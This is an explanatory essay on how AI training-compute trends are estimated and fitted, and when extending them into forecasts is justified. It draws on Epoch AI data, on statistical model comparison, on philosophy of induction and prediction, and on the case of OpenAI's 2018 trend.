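# Testing forecasts of AI training compute: when a historical trend can be trusted beyond its data

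## What a training-compute trend measures and how it is fitted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on non-integer numbers. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 2e25 FLOP means 2 times 10 to the 25th. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 4.7e17 FLOP to train. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26, or about a billion times as much. Both figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps the largest public database of AI models.

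Forecasters study compute partly because it is easy to count, whereas algorithms and data, which also drive AI progress, are hard to track. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, made this argument and reported that the compute behind 15 well-known systems had doubled every 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) assembled 123 systems and found slower growth. Epoch AI's database grew out of that paper. These studies fit growth curves to past models, and other people then extend the curves to estimate how much compute future models will use. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI itself recommended its growth rate as a baseline for future expectations.

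How far such an extension deserves trust depends first on what the points on the chart are. Most of them are estimates.

### Estimating the compute of one model

Epoch's staff record the developer's own FLOP figure when there is one. Otherwise they usually estimate it in one of two ways, both of which OpenAI used in 2018.

One way is to count the model's operations. A neural network is a web of connections, each with an adjustable weight. Passing one training example through the network (the forward pass) takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per connection, so two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards (the backward pass) takes about twice as many again. That makes six FLOP per connection per example, and for most language models, where each parameter corresponds to one connection, the rule becomes:

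training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Image networks such as AlexNet reuse the same parameters at many places in a picture, so there one counts the forward pass directly. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, and its developers ran 1.2 million images through it 90 times:

0.75e9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2e6 × 90 ≈ 4.9e17 FLOP

OpenAI prints 4.7e17 for the same sum, presumably from less rounded inputs.

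The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that it reaches in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. AlexNet's developers reported five to six days on two graphics chips with a peak speed of 1.58e12 FLOP per second, and OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33%:

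2 × (5.5 × 86,400 seconds) × 1.58e12 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0e17 FLOP

So the two routes agree to within a few per cent for AlexNet, but they can differ more for other models. For a 2016 Google system that searched automatically for good network designs, OpenAI's two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the methods report behind the 2022 dataset, compared the two routes on a few models and found differences of up to a factor of 1.7. Counting operations is the better method where the information exists, since the hardware route usually needs a guess about utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current rulebook, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

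Sevilla and colleagues built this uncertainty into their fits by assuming that every estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. That was reasonable for models whose developers had published papers about them. Epoch now grades its estimates. A "confident" estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch lists GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at 2.1e25 FLOP and grades the estimate speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time.

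### What the number leaves out

Developers usually train a model many times while they tune its design. Papers seldom report those trial runs, so Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run, and Epoch does the same. The series therefore tracks the size of single training runs, and a company could double its research computing without changing the trend.

Two smaller conventions also affect the data. Epoch counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers. Chips perform 16-bit operations faster, so when developers switched to them, part of the resulting gain showed up as growth in compute. Epoch also includes an earlier model's compute in the total for any model built on it. Google's PaLM and two later refinements of it, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, each appear in Epoch's table at 2.5e24 FLOP, so one very large run appears as three data points.

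The most extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. OpenAI's 2018 chart put its training compute at 300,000 times AlexNet's, or roughly 1.4e23 FLOP. Epoch AI's more recent table lists 6.5e20, about 200 times lower. The program learned by playing against itself, and Epoch AI noted in 2024 that most of its compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Different choices about whether to count those simulations probably explain most of the gap. A definitional choice that changes the estimate for the chart's largest model by a factor of 200 does not average out the way factor-of-two errors do across a few hundred models.

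### Fitting the line

If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises along a straight line. The standard method is therefore a log-linear fit:

log10(C) = a + b × t

Here C is a model's training compute and t is its release date in years. The intercept a sets the height of the line, and the slope b is the growth in OOM per year. Ordinary regression finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

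Authors report the slope in three different units, and comparing their results means converting between them:

growth factor per year = 10^b = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / b ≈ 3.6 / b

Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.6 months for all their systems from 2010 to 2022. That is 12 / 5.6 = 2.14 doublings per year, and 2^2.14 is 4.4, so compute grew 4.4x per year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude (OOM). Their doubling time for the largest systems alone, 9.9 months, is equivalent to 2.3x per year (0.36 OOM). OpenAI's 3.4 months is equivalent to 11.5x per year (1.06 OOM).

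Calculating annual growth from the doubling time is safer than calculating it from a rounded slope. The 2022 paper gives the slope of its main fit as 0.7 OOM per year, which would mean growth of 5x per year instead of 4.4x. Over four years, that is the difference between 625-fold and 375-fold growth.

Even a good fit in this field leaves wide scatter around the trend line. Epoch AI reports an R² of 0.60 for its regression on 428 notable models since 2010, meaning that release date accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute. The remaining 40% is large in absolute terms. For example, two notable models published in May 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the Allen Institute for AI's UnifiedQA, used 3.1e23 and 1.6e19 FLOP, which are more than four orders of magnitude apart.

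Most authors use a method called the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the growth rate. They draw a new list of models at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and refit the line, typically 1,000 times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% (or 90%) of the resulting slopes. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two in every round. Their interval for the 5.6-month doubling time was 5.0 to 6.2 months, or growth of about 3.8x to 5.3x per year. For the largest systems, with only 16 data points, it was 7.7 to 17.1 months.

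These intervals understate the real uncertainty in at least two ways. The procedure treats every model as separate evidence, so PaLM and its refinements count three times. It also assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent. An error shared by every estimate would raise or lower the whole line without changing its slope, which is the growth rate. But an error that grows over the years, for instance because recent developers disclose less, would change the slope, and random multipliers cannot reveal that. The intervals also cover only the slope. A prediction interval, which gives a range for the compute of the next individual model, has to be much wider.

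### Notable models, frontier models and record-setters

"The growth of training compute" can refer to three different series, and their growth rates differ.

The broadest set of models used to fit a trend includes all notable models. Epoch counts a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, received more than 1,000 citations, had historical importance or was widely used. Sevilla and colleagues used similar criteria and called the models that met them milestone systems. Frontier models are those that ranked near the top by training compute when they were released. Epoch usually uses the top ten, though some of its charts use the top five. Record-setters are models that used more training compute than any earlier model.

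Three releases within about two weeks in the spring of 2022 show the difference. PaLM, at 2.5e24 FLOP, set a record in Epoch's table. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, at 5.8e23 FLOP, ranked among the ten largest but set no record. The image generator Stable Diffusion, at 5e22 FLOP, was notable because it was widely used, but it was well outside the top ten. A fit to notable models includes all three, a fit to frontier models excludes Stable Diffusion, and a fit to record-setting models includes only PaLM.

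A trend fitted only to record-setting models is the most fragile, though these models seem the natural series for forecasting the size of the largest model. Sevilla and colleagues had fewer than ten of them after 2015 and warned against fitting a regression to them, because one unusually large project can change the slope. In their data, the record doubled every 7.5 months when AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master were excluded. When both were included, the doubling time was a year according to the paper's text and 8.5 months according to its table. The top-ten rule is a compromise that stays close to the largest models while supplying enough points to fit. In its 2024 update, Epoch tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and the growth rate for 2010–2024 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x per year.

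OpenAI's 2018 selection is closer to the frontier models than to the notable models, though it fits none of these definitions exactly. This is because OpenAI chose results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute.

| Dataset | Date | Models | Headline growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2018 | 15 | 11.5x per year, 2012–2018 |
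| Sevilla and colleagues | February 2022 | 123 (98 in the main fit) | 4.4x per year, milestone systems, 2010–2022 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 update | May 2024 | 333 | 4.1x per year for notable and 5.3x for frontier models (top 10), 2010–2024 |
| Epoch AI's database | November 2026 | over 3,700 | 5x per year, frontier language models (top 5), since 2020 |

In the last row, the database size comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and the growth rate from its *Trends in AI*, both updated in November 2026. The jump from 333 to 3,700 overstates how much the evidence has grown, because the larger number includes models that are not notable or have no compute estimate. When the database held about 2,700 models, only 428 qualified for the fit to notable models. The page reporting that fit gives two growth rates, 4.4x in its headline and 4.7x in its results table. The rows of this section's table differ in their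 inclusion rules as well as their dates, so the differences between them don't only reflect changes in how fast compute was growing.

### Extending the line

The observed window of a fit is the span of release dates that its data cover. The choice of window can matter more than anything else in the analysis: for 1952 to 2010 Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21.3 months, about 1.5x per year, against 4.4x for the window that begins in 2010. The forecast origin is the date and compute value from which someone extends the trend, and the horizon is the time from that origin to the date forecast. With an origin value C0, a growth factor g and a horizon of h years, the forecast is

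C = C0 × g^h

Training compute that starts at 1e24 FLOP and grows 4.4x per year reaches 1.9e25 FLOP after two years. At 2.3x per year it reaches 5.3e24 FLOP, and at 11.5x it reaches 1.3e26 FLOP. OpenAI had measured the 11.5x rate, but compute grew more slowly in later models.

A forecast's origin need not lie on the fitted line. A forecaster interested in the largest model will usually start from a record-setting model, because the line for notable models passes far below it, and take the growth rate from a series with more data. This assumes that compute grows as fast for the largest models as for the broader group. That assumption failed over 2010–2024, when compute grew 5.3x per year at the frontier and 4.1x per year for notable models, widening the gap between the two fitted lines about forty-fold.

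## Why describing past growth differs from forecasting future growth

A forecast made with C = C0 × g^h joins two claims, and they need different evidence.

"Training compute grew about 4x per year from 2010 to 2024" is a claim about models that already exist. It may be wrong, because the database lacks some models and has poor estimates for others, but more or better data can correct it. The growth rate also depends on which models are counted. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, it would have been 3.7x per year under Epoch's 2022 definition of a large-scale model, which required compute well above the average for the surrounding two years. It was 5.3x for models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released. These figures can both be right because they describe different sets of models, and anyone with the database can check them.

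Unlike a description of past growth, the forecast that training compute will grow about 4x per year to 2030 assumes that whatever produced the growth will keep producing it at the same rate. Data on models released up to 2024 cannot establish this, no matter how many models the data cover or how precisely developers report their compute. Epoch makes the assumption explicit by forecasting that growth of 4–5x per year will likely hold in the near future, "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs".

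The early history of the field shows how large the error can be when a forecast assumes that past growth will continue. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months across 19 systems from 1952 to 2009. The R² was 0.77, a tighter fit than the 0.70 they found for 2010 to 2022. The early trend line ends at about 2e14 FLOP. Extended at the same rate to early 2022, it reaches about 2e16 FLOP, but the line fitted to the later systems is at 6e22, about three million times higher. The early line still describes 1952–2009 equally well, but growth sped up afterward, and the high R² did not indicate that it would.

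### Curves that fit the same past

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is one of several shapes that a forecaster could extend. In its 2024 update Epoch compared four:

- A simple exponential has one growth rate throughout.
- A kinked exponential has two, and the two straight segments meet at a break date.
- A discontinuous exponential also has two, but the level may jump at the break.
- In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself keeps rising.

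Epoch scored the curves in two main ways. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, weighs closeness of fit against complexity:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of adjustable parameters in the curve, and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting curve. A lower score is better. The first term is necessary because a more flexible curve can never fit worse, since a straight line is a kinked curve with a bend of zero. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds ln(333), or 5.8 points, to the score. A gap of d points between two curves corresponds very roughly to odds of e^(d/2) to one.

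The other score is the cross-validation error. Epoch divided the models into ten groups, fitted the curve to nine of them, and measured the squared errors on the tenth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. A lower score is again better.

For notable models, the scores barely distinguish the two curves. BIC favors the simple exponential over the hyperbola by about four to one (1351.9 against 1354.5), while cross-validation slightly favors the hyperbola, with an error of 3.24 against 3.27. The square root of 3.27 is 1.8, so a typical held-out model was apparently 1.8 orders of magnitude away from the exponential, and the difference of 0.03 between the errors is negligible by comparison.

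Outside the window, though, these two curves diverge, because a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose that compute doubles in six months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times are then 6, 5.4, 4.86 months and so on, an infinite series that sums to 60 months, so compute would be infinite after five years.

Nobody would publish that as a forecast, because chips and electricity are finite. That knowledge comes from outside the chart, and it also counts against the simple exponential over a longer period. At 4.1x per year, compute would grow nearly two-trillion-fold in twenty years.

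For frontier models (top 10), the hyperbola scores far worse than the other curves, and both curves with a break score far better than the simple exponential. The data therefore rule out some curves, but those that remain still leave a forecaster with a wide choice. The last column of the table extends each curve's most recent growth rate for six years from a common starting point.

| Curve for frontier models (top 10) | BIC | Cross-validation error | Recent growth per year | Growth over six years |
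|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero* | | | | |
| Simple | 239.3 | 0.74 | 5.26x | 21,000-fold |
| Kinked | 201.4 | 0.63 | 3.33x | 1,400-fold |
| Discontinuous | 195.1 | 0.60 | 4.35x | 6,800-fold |
| Hyperbolic | 276.1 | 1.02 | – | – |
| *Without them* | | | | |
| Simple | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.30x | 22,000-fold |
| Kinked | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.17x | 5,300-fold |
| Discontinuous | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.82x | 13,000-fold |
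| Hyperbolic | 261.6 | 0.76 | – | – |

The forecasts start from Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5e25 FLOP in December 2023. With the Go programs in the data, the simple curve's growth rate gives about 1e30 FLOP at the end of 2029, the discontinuous curve's gives 3e29 and the kinked curve's gives 7e28. The highest forecast is about 16 times the lowest.

Confidence intervals for the growth rate don't account for this disagreement, because each one assumes that its curve has the right shape. Epoch's 90% interval is 4.9x to 5.7x for the simple curve and 2.8x to 4.1x for the kinked one, so the two don't overlap.

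### The effect of two Go programs

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind released in 2017, used far more compute than anything else of their time. Epoch prefers to leave them out because of their game simulations. The choice barely moves the simple exponential, from 5.26x to 5.30x per year, but it changes which curve has the lowest BIC. With the two programs in the data, the discontinuous curve leads by six points. Without them the kinked curve leads by less than two. (Epoch's main text describes the kinked curve as the best fit with the programs included, but its appendix gives the discontinuous curve the better score.)

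The two programs affect the recent growth rates because they pull the fitted line upwards just before the break, which both fits place in 2018. A kinked curve has to start its second segment from that raised point, so it then grows by only 3.33x per year. A discontinuous curve can first drop to the level of the later models, and it then grows by 4.35x per year. Without the two programs, the kinked curve's recent growth rate rises to 4.17x per year, and its six-year forecast nearly quadruples. The highest of the three forecasts is then 4 times the lowest, down from 16 times.

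Epoch concluded that recent frontier growth is best described as 4x per year, but it was not confident in this interpretation. That caution seems right. Without the Go programs, BIC still favors the kinked curve over the simple one by 21 points, and the kinked curve was also preferred in every one of Epoch's resampled datasets. By that standard, a slowdown around 2018 is a well-supported description of the data. But the two curves have cross-validation errors of 0.51 and 0.53, so including the slowdown makes almost no difference to predictive accuracy.

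Leaving out two models does no harm in a description of past growth as long as the author says so, but a forecast that leaves them out assumes that future frontier models will not resemble them.

For the same period, Sevilla and colleagues had instead treated the original AlphaGo, from late 2015, as the start of a separate trend of large-scale models, about two orders of magnitude above the regular ones. They chose its members by what they called an intuitive decision, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and wrote that the data allowed other interpretations. The two trends describe 2015–2022 well but break down when extended. In early 2022 the regular-scale trend stood at 2e22 FLOP and doubled every 5.6 months, while the large-scale trend stood at 8e23 FLOP and doubled every 9.9 months. At those rates the regular models overtake the large ones in a little under six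 years, which contradicts the definition of the two groups.

### What no amount of past data can supply

Better scoring methods would not remove the problem, because BIC and cross-validation estimate how well a curve predicts within the window. Malcolm Forster (2006) illustrates this in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success* with a close relative of BIC, the Akaike information criterion (AIC). He defines the accuracy that AIC estimates by imagining repeated samples from the same segment of a planet's path. For compute, that means other models from 2010–2024. Cross-validation has the same limit when it holds out models at random. When a 2016 model is held out, the fitting data still includes models from 2015 and 2017, but for a 2030 model it includes only earlier ones, the nearest from six years before.

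David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) gives the classic argument that describing the past and forecasting the future differ in principle. Hume observes that bread nourished him in the past, but experience gives certain information only about the objects it covered and "that precise period of time". It does not follow logically that other bread will nourish him in future, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot justify the inference either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, and defending that assumption by its good record is circular.

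Hume's argument applies to the sunrise as much as to compute, so it is no special reason to distrust a compute trend. He thought that only a fool or a madman would reject the guidance of experience. His argument shows that inferring the future from experience requires the premise that the future will resemble the past, but it doesn't help us decide which regularities we should expect to continue.

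That second problem is the subject of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called it the new riddle of induction. Goodman invented the word "grue" for objects that are either green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed by then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds first observed after that date. The University of Notre Dame's teaching notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* conclude that instances do not confirm every generalisation they fit.

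A forecaster can easily build a grue-like curve in which training compute grows at the fitted rate of 4.1x per year until the end of 2026 and at 1.5x per year from then on. If the forecaster stipulates the date and the later rate, the curve has no more fitted parameters than the simple exponential. The two curves are also identical over 2010–2024, so they have the same BIC and cross-validation error, and adding ten thousand more models from those years would not distinguish them.

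Goodman's answer to the riddle was that people rightly rely on terms with a long record of use in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. "Green" is entrenched in this sense and "grue" is not. Constant growth rates are somewhat entrenched, since forecasters in many fields use them. But a forecast in 2009 that training compute would grow about 1.5x per year until 2010 and 4.4x per year afterwards would have seemed arbitrary, and it would have been correct. A forecaster who dismisses a change in the growth rate at the end of 2026 therefore needs a better reason than that it seems arbitrary, and would have to look for one in the supply of chips, money and power.

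Forster suggests that agreement between separate measurements is a further kind of evidence, one that ordinary scores miss. Kepler's third law holds that the cube of a planet's distance from the sun, divided by the square of its orbital period, is the same for every planet. Finding the same ratio for each planet supports the theory in a way that a close fit to one orbit does not. Epoch has somewhat similar evidence. It measured growth separately for the top models of OpenAI (5.3x per year), Google DeepMind (4.9x) and Meta (7.1x), and it bases its 4–5x summary partly on how many approaches lead to that range. The agreement is loose, since the interval for OpenAI alone runs from 2.5x to 10.2x. The measurements are also not independent, because these companies compete with one another and their largest models make up much of the frontier series. At best, the agreement is evidence of a common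 cause, which can stop acting on all three companies at once.

### Predicting data and accommodating it

Forecasts that come true seem to deserve more trust than curves drawn afterwards. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. They say that a theory accommodates an observation if its author designed it to fit, and predicts the observation if it fits without such design. On most recent accounts, a theory can predict an observation that was already known. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein proposed general relativity, but Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, counts it as a prediction of the theory because it seemingly played no part in the theory's construction.

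Epoch's 2024 update contains an example of each. Starting from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4x per year gives 4e25 FLOP by December 2023, and growth of 5x gives 8e25. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra, released that month, is 5e25. The match is good, but Gemini Ultra and its contemporaries were among the models used to estimate the 4–5x rate, so this is accommodation rather than prediction. Epoch also estimated growth using only data up to June 2020, and found 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, those rates give a range of 1.8e25 to 2.7e26 FLOP for December 2023. The range includes the Gemini Ultra estimate, but its top is 15 times its bottom, compared with only twice for the range based on the 4–5x rate.

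Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a reason to be less impressed by the twofold range. Data contain noise, and a curve that follows the noise too closely will predict badly. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on the first part and then predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. If Penny's predictions succeed, she probably did not overfit the first part, but Annie's close fit gives no assurance that she avoided overfitting.

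Overfitting is easy to see in Epoch's results. For notable models, the 90% interval for the kinked curve's recent growth rate runs from 3.9x to 107,494x per year. In some resampled datasets, the best break came as late as October 2023, so the final slope was based on only a handful of months. This happened even though Epoch required at least ten data points on each side of the break to limit overfitting.

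But Hitchcock and Sober consider accommodation defective only where the method fails to guard against overfitting. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if others can calculate and compare AIC scores for both theories, it makes no difference who predicted what. Prediction matters when outsiders cannot see how Annie arrived at her curve.

A straight line through 333 models is hard to overfit because it has only two adjustable parameters. The larger risk comes from choosing the starting year, how to define the frontier, and how to treat the Go programs. BIC penalizes adding a kink to the line, but it doesn't penalize trying several definitions and keeping one. A forecaster who makes these choices before the new models appear can't tune them to the outcome. For compute trends, this is the main advantage of a successful prediction over a good fit to past data.

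The opposing view is that a theory's history is irrelevant to how well it is supported, which depends on what the theory implies, the data and background knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this position from John Stuart Mill, who thought successful predictions suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar", to John Maynard Keynes, who called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that predictions seem special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. That reason supports the hypothesis, and a guess made without one gains no support from preceding the data.

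Colin Howson, a later defender of the same view, used the example of an urn to argue that data can support a hypothesis built to fit them. Someone draws tickets from the urn many times, putting each back, and finds that a certain share are black. They infer that about the same share of all the tickets is black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was derived from them. By this reasoning, models from 2023 support a 4x trend equally whether an analyst predicted them in 2022 or fitted the curve to them in 2024. Someone who guessed 4x in 2018 without any grounds would deserve no extra credit.

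However, the urn's contents stay the same between draws, and the AI industry may not be that stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Worrall, another philosopher in the debate, holds that data used to fix a free parameter support the resulting theory only if the theory's core has support from elsewhere. For example, measuring the wavelength of sodium light from its interference fringes presupposes that light is a wave. In a compute trend, the growth rate is the free parameter and constant growth is the core. The data on the 333 models determine the rate if growth is constant. They can also be used to test whether growth was constant within the window, with mixed results, but they offer no support for constant growth beyond 2024. So even on the view most favourable to fitted curves, the assumption that the trend will persist needs separate evidence.

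Dellsén adds that accommodation has an advantage: nobody can manipulate data to suit a hypothesis that does not exist yet, so accommodated data are less open to suspicion. Dellsén has fraud in mind, but compute estimates that rest on judgement could be biased without it, because an estimator who knows the published trend may find a figure close to it more plausible. There is no sign that this has distorted Epoch's data, but it is a reason to give more weight to a forecast that matches a developer's own figure than to one that matches an outsider's estimate.

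The two camps disagree less about compute trends than their general positions suggest. Epoch publishes its data and code, so others can repeat the analysis with different starting years and definitions, which makes Hitchcock and Sober's reason for preferring prediction much weaker. But a model released in 2025 is valuable on either view, because growth could have changed that year, and the model is evidence of whether the premise held up to then. A forecast for 2030 still depends on the premise holding for the remaining five years.

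## How OpenAI's 2018 trend held as a description and failed as a forecast

The assumption that growth would persist failed almost at once for the first widely cited compute trend. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Amodei and Hernandez reported the 3.4-month doubling time, covers 15 systems released between mid-2012 and December 2017. It contains no forecast with a date or a probability. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends are "not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue", but also that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They expected AI-specific chips to help sustain the trend, and thought companies could move chips from running models to training them. They also expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips and physics to limit their efficiency, but thought the trend could last several more years with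 enough economic incentive.

Almost no outcome could have proved those statements wrong. OpenAI's Greg Brockman made a firmer forecast when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Carey (2018) quotes the testimony in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and calls it bold, because the cost of the largest training run would exceed private budgets within about that time. Doubling every 3.4 months for five years would multiply training compute by about 200,000. GPT-4, released a few months before the five years ended, used about 130 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

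In November 2019 OpenAI added older systems to the analysis and described a modern era running "from 2012 to now", with the same 3.4-month doubling time. The newest system on its chart was still AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, from December 2017, so the chart had no data for the last two years of that era.

### The missing growth after 2017

In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the researcher Alex Lyzhov (2021) estimated the compute of the most ambitious projects since OpenAI's post and added them to its chart. The largest run's compute grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten doublings in the three years before. By Lyzhov's estimates, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar (2.0e23 FLOP) and Google's chatbot Meena (1.8e23) used roughly as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and only GPT-3 used clearly more.

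OpenAI's forecast failed from either of two starting points, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on which is used. Lyzhov calculated that staying on OpenAI's fitted trend line would have required a model trained with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute. AlphaGo Zero was well above that line, so starting from it makes the shortfall much larger. Its training compute was 1.6e23 FLOP in October 2017, and doubling that every 3.4 months for 42 months gives about 8e26 FLOP in April 2021, or 2,700 times GPT-3's compute.

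Two years earlier, it had been possible to think that the trend was on course. DeepMind announced AlphaStar in a blog post in January 2019, and one reader used the post to estimate its training compute:

600 agents × 14 days × 16 chips × 4.2e14 FLOP per second × 50% utilisation ≈ 2.4e24 FLOP

Extending the 3.4-month trend from AlphaGo Zero gives 3.4e24 for that month. Lyzhov argued that the reader had misunderstood the post, because DeepMind had trained the 600 agents one after another within the 14 days. Lyzhov got 2.0e23 from the later scientific paper, which described a longer run with 12 types of agent. Another commenter said Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that carry them, and lowered the figure to 6e22. Epoch AI now lists 1.1e23. The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest. There were so few very large models in 2019 that a judgement about the whole trend could depend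 on one of them.

### The same slope from twice as many systems

A later analysis supports OpenAI's measurement of the slope, even though Lyzhov's result showed that the extrapolation had failed. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues examined the 31 systems in their dataset from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, twice as many as OpenAI had used. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months is close to that estimate and inside the interval.

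The check was only partly independent. Sevilla and colleagues estimated compute by OpenAI's methods and drew on earlier datasets, so the two lists share some systems, including AlphaGo Zero. But the check does test whether the trend depended on OpenAI's choice of systems. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* had pointed out that OpenAI's data described only the best-resourced projects. Sevilla and colleagues selected systems mainly for their influence and results, and still found nearly the same slope.

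Their interval also shows how imprecisely the 2012–2017 data measured the growth rate. It is equivalent to growth of between 3.8x and 19.5x per year. When they included systems up to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months, which is within the 2012–2017 interval.

### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other is that a separate trend of large-scale models split off in late 2015, and OpenAI mixed it with the regular one.

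If all the models are treated as one trend, the doubling time was 3.7 months up to AlphaZero and 4.5 months afterwards. The intervals for these two figures overlap almost entirely, so the evidence for a change in slope is weak. The two periods combined have a longer doubling time, 5.7 months, than either has separately, because the line drops between them. The earlier line ends at about 1e21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts at about 5e19, twenty times lower. A single trend would have to fall abruptly as well as slow down, and a change in how the whole field trained its models would not easily explain the fall. More likely, the few huge projects of 2016 and 2017 raised the end of the earlier line.

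This favours separating the large models from the rest. Sevilla and colleagues preferred this two-trend account because it "seems to better predict developments after 2017" and because funding had changed sharply.

Their published fits allow a rough check of the first reason. The check extends each earlier line 50 months, from its December 2017 level to February 2022, and compares the result with the line fitted to the later models. For all models, the extension gives 1e21 × 2^(50 / 3.7), or about 1e25 FLOP.

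| Group | Doubling time to December 2017 | Doubling time afterwards | Earlier line extended to February 2022 | Later line in February 2022 | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.7 months (31 models) | 4.5 months (62) | 1e25 FLOP | 1e23 FLOP | about 100 times |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months (24) | 4.2 months (47) | 2e23 FLOP | 3e22 FLOP | about 7 times |
| Large-scale | 3.0 months (7, from September 2015) | 8.7 months (15) | 3e28 FLOP | 6e23 FLOP | about 50,000 times |

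The claim is fair for regular-scale models, since their slope barely changed and an overshoot of 7 times after four years is much better than one of 100 times. But the claim is badly wrong for the largest models. An analyst who had separated the two groups at the end of 2017 would have found training compute doubling every 3.0 months across seven large models, with an R² of 0.95, and would have forecast even faster growth than OpenAI's trend implied. Splitting the data into two trends therefore still leaves a slowdown to explain, and a much sharper one than a single trend does. Sevilla and colleagues noticed that large-scale growth looked slow next to regular growth and suggested noise might be the reason. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the change within the large-scale group, where the interval for the doubling time was 2.1 to 3.5 months before AlphaZero and 5.4 to 14.6 months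 after it.

Even the success with regular-scale models came in hindsight, because the models released after 2017 were already in the dataset when Sevilla and colleagues formed the two-trend account. They set their threshold afterwards to match a group picked by eye. It counts a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years before or after it. Nobody could have applied this rule to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, because the rule requires data on models from 2018 and 2019. It also makes the regular trend look steadier than it was, since it moves any unusually large model to the other group.

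The choice of threshold seems to matter little. Sevilla and colleagues listed 13 systems, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go on either side of it. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 expanded the large-scale group from 20 models to 32, but its doubling time only rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months. Slow growth is therefore a fairly robust description of the large-scale group, but this doesn't show that the group is a real category.

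Funding is better evidence that the category is real, because it comes from outside the chart. The paper cites cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These are far more than typical projects cost, which supports a separate category. But they fall over time, which fits a few exceptional DeepMind projects better than the start of a lasting trend in budgets. The estimates are also uncertain. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost about $35 million at public cloud prices, but only about $3 million at what the chips probably cost Google. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that without inside knowledge they could not tell whether such projects were a separate category or a continuation of the old trend.

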